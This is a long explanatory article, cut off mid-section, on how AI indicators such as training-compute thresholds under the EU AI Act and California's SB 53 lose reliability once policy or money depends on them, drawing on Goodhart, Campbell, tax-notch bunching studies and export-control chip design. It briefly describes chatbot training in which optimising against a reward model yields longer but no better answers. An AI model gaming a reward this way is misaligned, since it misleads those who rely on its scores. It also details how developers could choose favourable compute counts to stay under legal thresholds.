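# When AI indicators become targets: how measures change once policy or investment depends on them

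## What happens when an indicator starts to decide money or law

An AI indicator is a measured quantity that people treat as evidence of something harder to observe, such as how capable or dangerous an AI model is. Examples include benchmark scores, company revenue and the size of a training run. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, began as a research statistic for comparing models. It now has legal force in the European Union. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model ranks with the most advanced in existence, and its developer takes on duties it would have avoided with a slightly smaller training run.

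The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one basic arithmetic step on numbers that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation. A FLOP count is a total, not a speed, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) compares it to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 processor running for a week at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. The European threshold corresponds to roughly 53,000 such chips running at that speed for a week.

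European legislators want to know which models could do large-scale harm. They use compute as a proxy, an indicator that stands in for what they are concerned about because it is easier to measure. Heim and Koessler defend compute as the best first filter available, while calling it an "imperfect proxy for risk". The threshold of 10^25 operations is also a trigger, meaning an indicator value at which a legal duty, a company commitment, a contract term or an investment decision takes effect.

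According to the European Commission, a developer must notify it within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it. The developer may argue in the notification that the model lacks the capabilities the law presumes. The extra duties stop applying if the Commission accepts this argument. Otherwise, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. It enforces these duties with fines from 2 August 2026.

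Other triggers work on the same principle, with very different degrees of legal force.

| Where | Indicator and value | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP of training compute | Notification, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| Commission guidelines on the AI Act | More than 10^23 FLOP, for a model that generates language, images or video | Usually a "general-purpose" model: technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content |
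| Commission guidelines on the AI Act | A modification that uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute | Whoever modifies the model becomes a provider with duties of its own |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, and more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue | The fullest set of duties, including a published safety framework |
| Developers' own safety frameworks | A level of dangerous ability that the developer defines | Stronger safeguards, under the company's own commitment |
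| Private investment | Run rate: recent revenue scaled up to a year | A higher or lower valuation |

Only the first and fourth rows are statute. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, and the last two rows rest on promises and bargaining. The table omits New York's RAISE Act because it takes effect only on 1 January 2027. Triggers can also be withdrawn or blocked. Pistillo and colleagues recount that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the first compute threshold, at 10^26 operations, and that President Trump revoked the order on taking office. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, began with the same figure. The legislature added a second condition of 100 million dollars in compute cost, and the governor vetoed the bill. Anyone who suspects that a rule changed developers' behaviour can look at what they did once the rule was gone.

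### Goodhart and Campbell

The suspicion that a number will stop working once something depends on it is older than AI policy. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted a quantity they could steer to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of the money supply that had tracked national income most steadily, but by 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British monetary economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once it is put under pressure for control purposes. Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984) described Britain's experience after a 1971 policy change as "troublesome and at times unhappy".

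Goodhart meant his law as a joke. In a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he says it was a throwaway line based on limited observation. He adds that it had none of the theory behind the Lucas critique, the argument that people adapt to a new policy, so relationships estimated under the old one no longer hold. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

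Goodhart's observation was more careful than the slogan. An oil shock, high inflation and a property bust had disturbed monetary relationships everywhere, so some breakdown was to be expected, but the breakdowns seemed worst in the monetary aggregates that governments had chosen as targets. Even this comparison overstates the effect of targeting. Governments had chosen the aggregates with the best records, and such records are usually partly luck, so some of the extra deterioration would have happened even if no bank or borrower had changed its behaviour.

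Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, argued in *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (1979) that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it becomes. He added that the indicator will then tend to distort the process it is supposed to monitor. His clearest case was a school experiment in Texarkana, where outside contractors earned money according to how far each pupil's test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test, and defended themselves by pointing out that the contract defined the goal as higher scores on that test. Campbell conceded that most of his evidence was anecdotal.

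Under the second half of Campbell's law, using an indicator to make decisions can also distort the process it is meant to monitor. In Texarkana, the score lost its value as evidence, and the children also got worse teaching. An AI developer that spends months preparing a model for one benchmark may end up with a misleading score and a model less suited to other tasks.

### Four mechanisms

"Goodhart's law" now covers several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four of them in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They start from a regulator who cares about a goal G but can see only a metric M, and who accepts whatever scores above a cut-off on M.

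The regressional kind is purely statistical. If the metric M equals the goal G plus random noise, a high M reflects both a high G and good luck, so an investor who funds the best scorer among twenty similar models is partly funding luck. When capability and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, a model that scores 20 points above average is expected to be only 10 points above average in capability. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest kind to deal with, because anyone who knows the size of the noise can mark the score down accordingly. But how easy it is to correct for depends on how the noise is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows only a weak effect for normally distributed errors, but if very large errors are common enough, with a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, the correlation between metric and goal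 turns negative among the top scores. A benchmark might well have such errors if the occasional model has seen the answers in training, because most errors would be small and a few would be very large.

Extremal failure happens when selecting for high scores pushes an indicator into a range where it no longer tracks what it was meant to measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can handle. In AI, a benchmark may track ability well among mid-scoring models but poorly near the maximum score, where the last few points depend on questions with faulty answer keys.

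Causal failure occurs when someone intervenes on a metric that moves with the goal only because a third factor affects both. The metric changes, but the goal does not. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from chatbot training, where a second model scores the answers. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, the scoring model may learn to reward length, and training the chatbot to score higher then produces longer answers that are no better.

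The adversarial kind involves another party with its own goals, such as a developer that adds the test questions to its training data because a contract depends on the result. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish a party that exploits the regulator's metric for its own goals from one whose goals the regulator has changed by offering a reward. They call the second case a cobra effect, after the story, possibly a legend, that a bounty on cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. Most triggers in AI policy and finance fall into this second case because they attach a cost or a payment to the number.

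The first two mechanisms require only selection. The third requires an action, but a mistaken or short-sighted one is enough. None of these three requires intent to deceive, and the fourth does not strictly require it either. For example, a developer that tries thirty training recipes and keeps the one with the best benchmark result widens the gap between score and capability without deceiving anyone.

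*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the taxonomy's adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that its regressional category does not seem to match anything the original law was about. The first objection is more serious for AI indicators, because grouping fraud, diligent test preparation and the choice of a favourable training recipe together does little to help a regulator tell which of them has occurred. The taxonomy also leaves open how much damage to expect, and a small model is more helpful for estimating that.

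### A score that developers can buy

Let a developer's score be its capability plus the effort it spends on the score alone. Call the reward for one extra point r. Developers differ in how cheaply they can add points without improving the model, and g measures that gaming ability. Suppose that adding e points costs a developer e²/(2g), so that each further point costs more than the last. The developer gains r × e from those points and does best by stopping where the next point costs exactly what it earns, which gives e = r × g. The score is then

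score = capability + r × g.

Take four invented developers, with gaming ability unrelated to capability and no upper limit on the score.

| Developer | Capability | Gaming ability g | Score at r = 0 | Score at r = 5 | Score at r = 10 | Score at r = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 3 | 40 | 55 | 70 | 100 |
| B | 50 | 1 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 70 |
| C | 60 | 4 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 140 |
| D | 70 | 2 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 110 |
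| Correlation of score with capability | | | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.45 |

Each developer's capability is the same throughout the table. With no reward, the score tracks capability perfectly. At r = 10, the most capable developer, D, scores below C, and the least capable, A, scores above B. At r = 20, the score correlates at 0.45 with capability and at 0.89 with gaming ability, so a buyer who ranks developers by score is mostly ranking them by gaming ability.

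Gaming distorts the ranking because developers differ in their ability to game. If all four had the same gaming ability, 2.5, every score at r = 10 would rise by 25 points and the correlation would stay at 1.00. Comparisons among the four models would still be accurate, but a comparison with a fixed number or with last year's scores would show 25 points of progress that never happened. Triggers are fixed numbers, so even uniform gaming can defeat them. Where a rule rewards a low reading, as a compute threshold does, developers push the number down instead of up, and the arithmetic is otherwise the same.

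The example simplifies a result from *Muddled Information*, by the economists Frankel and Kartik (2019). They study people who differ both in how they would behave if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can game the judgment. As the stakes rise, observed behaviour reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural behaviour that the observer wanted to see. They also find that showing the behaviour to more observers can make it less informative for those already watching. Applied to AI, that would mean researchers could lose a useful benchmark because investors began to use it too.

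In a companion paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), Frankel and Kartik conclude that a decision-maker should commit in advance to relying on such data less than would otherwise seem right. In the table, halving the reward from 20 to 10 raises the correlation from 0.45 to 0.71. The drawback is that the decision-maker then makes less use of a better number. A legal threshold also leaves little room for partial reliance, because it either applies or does not.

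The figure of 0.45 depends heavily on the assumptions and is not an estimate of anything in the AI industry. If the most capable developers were also the best at gaming, the correlation would fall more slowly or hardly at all; if the weaker ones gamed hardest, it would fall faster. The cost of gaming also matters. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models predictions about people who can alter their own data at a cost. When costs rise with the square of the alteration, as in the table, the resulting bias grows with the square of the weight that the prediction puts on each input, because a heavier weight both encourages more alteration and increases the effect of each altered unit. When costs depend on the percentage change instead, the standard statistical correction no longer suits the problem.

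### Telling gaming from drift

An indicator can stop tracking capability even if nobody gamed it, because luck, extrapolation and technical progress can also produce a gap between the two. Four questions help distinguish gaming from these other causes.

1. What did the indicator measure, and what did people take it to show?
2. Who gained from a different number?
3. Did anyone's behaviour change when the trigger arrived?
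4. Would an innocent explanation fit the facts equally well?

The answers to the third and fourth questions provide most of the evidence. The answer to the second provides the least, because somebody nearly always gains. The beneficiary may even be the authority that set the target. Goodhart noted that officials want to show that they have met their targets, and may be lenient about manipulation that lets them claim success.

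Texarkana meets all four criteria for documented gaming. The test measured a fixed set of items, the contractors earned money from higher scores, an outside evaluator found them teaching those items, and handing out the answers to one exam is not ordinary good teaching.

A developer might use 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a new model that matches an older one trained above the European threshold. The developer benefits by escaping the automatic presumption. But training with less compute saves money whether or not a law exists, and Heim and Koessler regard such efficiency improvements as gradual technical progress rather than active circumvention. This case is therefore ordinary drift, or at most suspected gaming. An internal memo about the threshold, or a training run that stopped short of its planned length, would change that classification.

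## How training compute is counted

A developer has to decide which computation counts toward a model and then estimate the total number of operations, because no instrument measures this directly. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) covers both steps. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, so the annex largely determines how compute is counted toward the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

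### Two ways to estimate it

The hardware method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute can be calculated as C = N × L × H × U, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of processors, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the peak theoretical speed of one processor in FLOP per second, and U is the average share of that peak the processors achieved. The Commission gives the example of an unnamed language model whose developer used 370,000 processor-hours on Nvidia H100 chips. N × L is then 370,000 × 3,600 processor-seconds, and H is 989 trillion FLOP per second. If U is assumed to be 50%, C is roughly 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

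U is the hardest of the four to estimate. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, including Heim, 2025), written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts typical utilisation in language-model training between 20% and 60%. A developer that recorded 5.5 million H100-hours would calculate 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP if it assumed 35% utilisation and 8.8 × 10^24 if it assumed 45%. For H, the developer must use the chip's peak speed for the number format it trained in, because halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles that speed. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

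The architecture method starts from the model. For large language models of the standard "dense" kind, which use all their parameters at every step, the approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The formula 6PD estimates training compute, where P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments the model processes. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, which produces a prediction, takes about two, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and Erben and colleagues would count only that fraction. The formula is crude but fairly accurate. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, against 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation.

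Across 23 models for which both estimates were available, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods' estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, though the annex to their study gives the harmonic mean, which is slightly lower. The Commission instead accepts a single estimate by any method, as long as the developer judges it accurate to within 30%, a smaller margin than the average gap between the two methods.

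### What goes into the total

The choice of which training stages to count matters more than it used to. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reports that pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, made up 90–99% of training compute when legislators drafted the AI Act. Later stages have grown since, and Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about 20% for those stages in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason step by step.

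As a general rule, the Commission counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities before release. This includes compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers.

A developer must count the computation used to generate private synthetic data, meaning training examples that a model generated and that the public cannot access. This includes the samples the developer threw away. If it generated 100 samples and trained on the best ten, all 100 count, because it could not have picked the best ten without generating the rest. The developer must also count the training behind any existing weights (the learned parameters of a model) that it merges, averages or uses as a starting point.

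The Commission lets developers leave out the compute they spend on:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because it may be impossible to tell from other public data;
- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), which only diagnose;
- exploratory research and failed experiments that help only through what the researchers learned;
- training the parent model in distillation, where one model learns from the outputs of another;
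- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning;
- recomputing activations, intermediate results that a developer calculates again to save memory.

Evaluations and recomputed activations add nothing to a model's capabilities, so excluding them follows from the general rule. Parent models and reward models do add to capabilities, but they are exempt because counting their compute is impractical. Erben and colleagues give the example of UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated answers for training models on preferences. It drew on 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute, and nobody can say what share of each model's training ended up in the data.

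The Commission uses a narrower definition for models outside the systemic-risk class. For the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which identifies general-purpose models, it counts only computation that directly updates the model's parameters.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, published different recommendations in 2024, before the Commission's. *Measuring Training Compute* also leaves out recomputation and discarded branches, and counts operations equally at any precision. It would allow approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. If several variants of one foundation model exceed a threshold, the developer would report only the best one in a given period, such as six months, and could use its own evaluation to choose it. The Forum concedes that variants may have qualitatively different capabilities, so a regulator could miss one that is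 weaker overall but more dangerous in some respect. The recommendations include no rule for synthetic data or distillation, the two items that can substantially change the total under the European rules.

Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, even when the data are private, because the same dataset could train other models. They would count it only if the generated data depend on the current state of the model in training, as when a game-playing system learns from matches against itself. They acknowledge that this fits poorly with the AI Act, whose recitals name synthetic data generation among the activities to count. They also worry about treating a company that makes its own data differently from one that buys it. The Commission's test avoids this in principle because it depends on whether the data are public, but a company that buys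 private data may not know how much compute the seller used.

The largest disagreement concerns combined models. Suppose a developer builds a mixture of experts from ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP. Under the Commission's rule on existing weights, the total appears to be 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model's compute, 10^25 FLOP, because they argue that combining models mostly pools abilities they already had. They acknowledge that a developer could exploit this method to hide compute, though they knew of no evidence that any had.

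### Distilled models, and a possible revision

The Commission exempts the training of parent models "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", but lawyers have not all read this exemption in the same way. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm summary from Technology's Legal Edge, says that anyone who distils or quantises a model must take the original model's compute into account. For distillation, this contradicts the text of the guidelines.

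The summary looks right for quantised models. Quantisation stores existing weights at lower precision, so the compute that trained those weights still counts. The same applies to a distilled model that starts from some of its parent's weights. Training the parent is otherwise exempt, but the compute used to run it to produce private training data counts.

The Commission treats everything a developer does after a large pre-training run as part of a single model's life, and mentions distillation among the techniques that blur where one model ends and the next begins. If a developer distils a small model from its own large one without another large pre-training run, the small model might therefore inherit the large model's duties, whatever its own FLOP count, but the guidelines do not resolve this.

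The Commission says its list of exemptions may change as technology evolves, and it has already raised a related threshold once. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the consultation draft suggested 10^22 FLOP as the threshold for a general-purpose model, while the final text uses 10^23. The Commission explains that its examples below 10^23 were research models from non-commercial groups, which it decided were unrepresentative.

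There is no good evidence that the European Commission revised the guidelines in 2026. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, dates them to 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the date on the Commission's document. This is probably a misprint, because 18 July 2026 was a Saturday and the firm describes no change of content. In April 2026, the Commission's online answers to common questions still gave the 2025 thresholds and mentioned no revision, though this does not rule out one in July.

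### One model, four totals

A hypothetical model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 13 trillion tokens. The architecture formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.3 × 10^13 = 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer also used a larger teacher model, trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, to generate private synthetic data. Generating the data took 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer kept a tenth of the samples. Reinforcement learning took another 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, excluding reward model training. The table gives the totals under four counting rules in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the 10^25 threshold appears as 10.

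| | Commission's rule | Only kept samples count | No synthetic data counts | Teacher's training counts too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Synthetic data | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Teacher's training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| **Total** | **10.3** | **8.95** | **8.8** | **40.3** |
| Above the threshold? | Yes | No | No | Yes |

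The model and its abilities are the same in every column. Under the Commission's rule, it exceeds the threshold by 3%, and only because the discarded samples count. The rule exempts the teacher's training, which would put the model at four times the threshold if it counted. How this exemption affects the use of compute as a sign of capability is a separate question from how to apply it.

The third column follows the approach of Erben and colleagues. The developer could get the same result under the Commission's rule by publishing the synthetic dataset, though it would probably have to publish all of it. If it released only the tenth it had trained on, the discarded samples would arguably still count as private, and the total would be 1.015 × 10^25, still just above the threshold. The Commission sets no deadline for making the data public.

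California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher and defines the count more briefly. It counts integer and floating-point operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data or distillation. If every number in the example were ten times larger, the Commission's method would give 1.03 × 10^26, above the Californian threshold, while training and reinforcement learning alone would give 8.8 × 10^25, below it. Whether the model crossed the threshold would depend on whether generating the data was part of the "training run", which the statute doesn't specify.

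### The 30% margin

The Commission defines the permitted error relative to the developer's estimate. An estimate of 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP is acceptable if the true figure is between 5.6 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25, and the top of that range is above the threshold. If the estimate is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25, the model could be above or below the threshold. The hypothetical model falls within this band under every rule in the table except the one that adds the teacher model's compute.

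The margin allows for honest uncertainty, especially before training is complete. It does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25, and a developer that knows its model has passed 10^25 must notify the Commission. But the developer chooses the method, so if one defensible calculation gives 8.0 × 10^24 and another gives 1.04 × 10^25, it has an obvious reason to prefer the first. It would take evidence about developers' models, not just the existence of the margin, to show whether they actually position themselves just below the threshold.

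Developers must document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, which offers some protection because choices that favour the developer should be on record. Those choices are harder to find below the threshold, where developers send no notification and the Commission's AI Office has to request the technical documentation that contains the figure. Above the threshold, developers report their compute to two significant figures, although a 30% margin hardly supports that precision. The notification for the hypothetical model would list its compute as 1.0 × 10^25, which is the threshold itself.

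Developers must estimate a model's training compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep monitoring their compute for as long as the model is in use. Any later training they do themselves adds to the same total, so a model released at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP would reach the threshold after another 0.5 × 10^24 FLOP of the developer's own fine-tuning.

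### When someone else modifies the model

When another company does the extra training, however, it becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. The compute needed to train on a given amount of new data is proportional to the number of parameters.

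For an ordinary general-purpose model, the new provider's duties cover only the modification. If the original was in the systemic-risk class, the law presumes that the modified model is too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and take on all the extra duties. The Commission expects few modifications to reach this level for now and calls the criterion primarily forward-looking.

A company that modifies a model often will not know how much compute was used to train the original. If it cannot estimate the figure either, the Commission sets the limit for the modification at a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. For example, if the original was trained with 10^26 FLOP, a company that knows this can use up to 3.3 × 10^25 before it becomes a provider, ten times as much as a company that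 does not.

The rule also appears to leave a gap. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and an unrelated company adds 2.0 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the addition is only 22% of the original, below the one-third criterion, so the second company does not become a provider. The first company did not do the extra training, so neither has to notify the Commission. The model would have crossed the threshold if the original developer had done or commissioned the same work. Erben and colleagues proposed adding the two amounts together in such cases. The Commission could still regulate the model, because the one-third criterion is only indicative and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

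### What an outsider can check

Erben and colleagues distinguish two problems for a regulator. A developer may declare less compute than it used to train a known model, or may not declare a training run at all.

The easiest way to check declared compute is to compare the hardware and architecture estimates with each other and with a third estimate based on the energy used in training. The AI Office can demand the underlying documents, but the developer supplies nearly all of the inputs, so a developer that falsified them consistently would pass. Even honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues treat a discrepancy as evidence of non-compliance only when it is implausibly large, such as more than tenfold. The check might therefore reveal a tenfold understatement, but not one of 13%, the difference between 1.03 × 10^25 and 8.95 × 10^24.

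Cloud companies could provide more independent evidence, because they record which customers rent how many chips, for how long and in what configuration. These records put an upper bound on the compute used in a training run without relying on the developer's account. They do not show how much of that compute falls under one of the Commission's exemptions, because they do not distinguish failed experiments from the final run. The bound is also less useful when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, or when a developer splits its work between several suppliers. Erben and colleagues add that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, where European law is harder to enforce.

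A regulator could look for undeclared training runs by requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks must under anti-money-laundering rules. It could also map the world's large chip clusters from company announcements, sales records and satellite images. Few organisations own enough chips to train at this scale, so the list of suspects would be short, but showing that one of them trained a particular model is harder.

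A regulator can also check declared compute against performance. More compute tends to produce better test results, so a model that does much better than its declared compute would predict deserves a closer look. This check needs no confidential information, but it would flag many honest developers. The hypothetical model learned from a teacher model trained with almost three times as much compute as the student declared, and for that reason alone it might well score higher than predicted.

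More reliable proof would need chips that log their own activity for inspectors. Erben and colleagues judge that this technology is not yet available, and using it comprehensively would take agreement among governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers. Until then, employees who saw the other calculations are best placed to reveal that a developer chose a convenient estimate. They might know, for example, that a second calculation came out above the threshold. European whistleblower protection already covers employees who report breaches of the AI Act.

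## Staying just under a threshold

Tax economists have a method for detecting whether people position themselves just below a threshold, and it could in principle be applied to AI developers and the 10^25 FLOP line. They study notches, which are thresholds where total cost or obligation jumps, giving people a reason to stay just below. The usual evidence of a response is bunching, which means that more cases fall just on the favourable side of the threshold than would be expected if the threshold did not exist.

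Pakistan's income tax had more than thirty notches in the late 2000s, cutoffs where the tax owed jumped because each bracket's rate applied to a person's whole income. For the self-employed, the rate rose from 4% to 5% at 200,000 rupees. Someone who earned exactly 200,000 kept 192,000. Earning one more rupee cut that to about 190,000, and take-home pay did not recover until earnings reached 202,105. Economists call this a dominated range, because anyone in it could work less and keep more. Ordinary tax brackets have no such range, because the higher rate applies only to income above the cutoff.

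### Measuring the excess

Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem worked out how to measure responses to these notches in *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities* (2013). Waseem, in *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, a thesis that contains a version of the same study, sets out the procedure. It starts by sorting taxpayers into narrow income bins, 500 rupees wide, and counting them. The next step is to fit a smooth curve to the counts while ignoring a window around the cutoff, where the notch may have moved people:

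c_j = Σ β_i × (z_j)^i + Σ γ_k × 1[z_j = k] + ν_j

Here c_j is the number of taxpayers in bin j, z_j is their income and ν_j is an error term. The first sum is a polynomial, with i running from 0 to 5 for the self-employed. The second sum covers only the bins inside the window, from z_L to z_U. 1[z_j = k] equals one for bin k and zero for every other bin, so each bin in the window gets its own adjustment γ_k and does not affect the fitted polynomial. Dropping the second sum leaves the counterfactual ĉ_j, an estimate of how many taxpayers each bin would contain without the notch.

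Two comparisons follow, with z* as the cutoff:

excess mass B = sum of (c_j − ĉ_j) from z_L up to z*

missing mass M = sum of (ĉ_j − c_j) from just above z* up to z_U

The lower end of the window is easy to set by eye because the spike is sharp. The upper end, z_U, is harder to set because the people who moved came from a wide range of incomes. Kleven and Waseem start with z_U just above the cutoff and raise it in steps, refitting the curve each time, until the number of people missing above the cutoff (M) equals the excess number below it (B). This assumes that everyone missing from above the cutoff has moved to just below it.

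Nobody who understood the tax and could adjust their income would stay in the dominated range, so the number of people who do stay shows how many failed to notice the notch or were unable to respond. If the range still contains 80% of the taxpayers expected without the notch, only a fifth responded, and bunching would have been about five times larger if everyone had been free to respond.

Waseem's data cover about four million tax returns from 2006 to 2009. At the four notches that allow the cleanest estimates for the self-employed, the number of extra people just below the line was 1.7 to 5.5 times the number normally expected in one income bin, but 51–86% of those in the dominated ranges had not responded. Wage earners bunched much less, and as many as 90% of those in dominated ranges did not respond. Some of this was due to confusion. Around 15–30% of self-employed people in dominated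 ranges filed returns on which the tax did not match the declared income, compared with 5–10% of those just below a notch. People also learned over time. Among self-employed people who filed every year and did not round their income, the share just below a notch rose from 25% in 2006 to 32% in 2009. A study of a new threshold could therefore find little bunching because it was done too early.

The size of a spike is a poor guide to how strongly people react to taxes in general. For most notches, Waseem estimates that the self-employed would have declared only about 0.05–0.25% more income if the share they kept of each extra rupee had risen by 1%. The spikes were large because the incentive at a notch is extreme. Likewise, a cluster of AI models below 10^25 FLOP would not prove that the AI Act's duties are very expensive, because even a modest fixed cost can outweigh the value of a little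 extra compute.

About 60% of the self-employed declared their income in whole thousands, and legislators also tend to set thresholds at round numbers, so some people would report an income at a cutoff even if no tax depended on it. Kleven and Waseem corrected for this by measuring the spikes at similar round numbers where the tax rate did not change.

### Changing the number or changing the thing

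A spike alone doesn't show whether people changed what they did or only what they declared. In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, an earlier draft of the Pakistani study, Kleven and Waseem (2012) separated the two for wage earners by comparing declared taxable income with the wages that employers reported independently. About two-thirds of the response also appeared in the employers' figures, which suggests that this part was real. They could not check the self-employed this way because nobody else reported their income.

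French employment law is a more contested example. A firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. Far more firms report 49 employees than 50 in their tax returns. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used this pattern to estimate what the duties cost. Without a threshold, the number of firms should fall smoothly as size increases, following a power law. The French data show a bulge just below 50, a valley just above it and fewer firms than expected at all larger sizes. Garicano and colleagues inferred from the size of these distortions that the rules are equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour for larger firms. They put the loss to the French economy at about 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

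These estimates assume that firms declare their headcount honestly, if imprecisely. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, rebuilt the same headcount from payroll records, which employers have to file for each worker and cannot easily falsify. The spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that declared too few employees rose from about 50% to 70% right at the threshold, so careless counting cannot explain the difference between the two counts. The understatements also matched the amount needed to declare exactly 49. Declaring one employee too few became much more common at a true size of 50, declaring two too few at 51, and so on.

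Firms had little to lose by under-reporting, because the headcount on the tax return did not affect their tax bill and errors carried no tax penalty. Under-reporting was useful because outsiders could not calculate the legal headcount, which follows a different and complicated definition, so unions looking for firms without a works council often had only the declared figure. The share of firms with a works council, or trying to elect one, jumped from around 25% to 60% once *declared* size passed 49, so in practice the law applied to firms that reported being large enough.

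Garicano and colleagues had doubted that misreporting mattered much, partly because employers who lied to the authorities risked heavy fines and prison. They also reported similar cost estimates from payroll data, which still showed a break at 50, though a weaker one. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, compared firms on either side of the line and found signs that the threshold had only limited effects on performance and growth. The staircase pattern of understatements is hard to explain unless firms understated their size deliberately, so much of the spike at 49 probably came from false reporting. It is less clear how much the duties cost the firms that complied.

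Developers calculate their own training compute, and outsiders rarely have independent records to check it against. If declared totals clustered just below 10^25 FLOP, developers might have done smaller training runs, but they might instead have chosen a favourable calculation within the European Commission's 30% error margin or lied, either of which would leave the models unchanged.

### Chips designed to the limit

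The best-documented case in AI of staying just under a threshold involves hardware, and the product itself was changed. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that had both a processing performance score of at least 4,800 and a connection speed to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992 and a connection speed of exactly 600 GB/s.

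Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same processing performance but a connection speed of 400 GB/s. The company told Reuters in November 2022 that the chip met the government's test for reduced export control. It later made the H800, a similarly modified version of the more powerful H100. The slower connections were a handicap in large training runs, which spread one model over many chips that constantly exchange results. But engineers could work around this, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

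In October 2023, the Commerce Department dropped the connection-speed condition and restricted chips on their score alone, now called total processing performance, if it was 4,800 or more. The department also added performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that manufacturers could not avoid the restrictions by selling several small chips in place of a large one. Data-centre chips with lower scores could also face restrictions if they scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres were exempt if they scored below 4,800.

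Nvidia's next products for China closely fitted the new limits. The figures for the H20, L20 and L2 come from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, which published them in November 2023.

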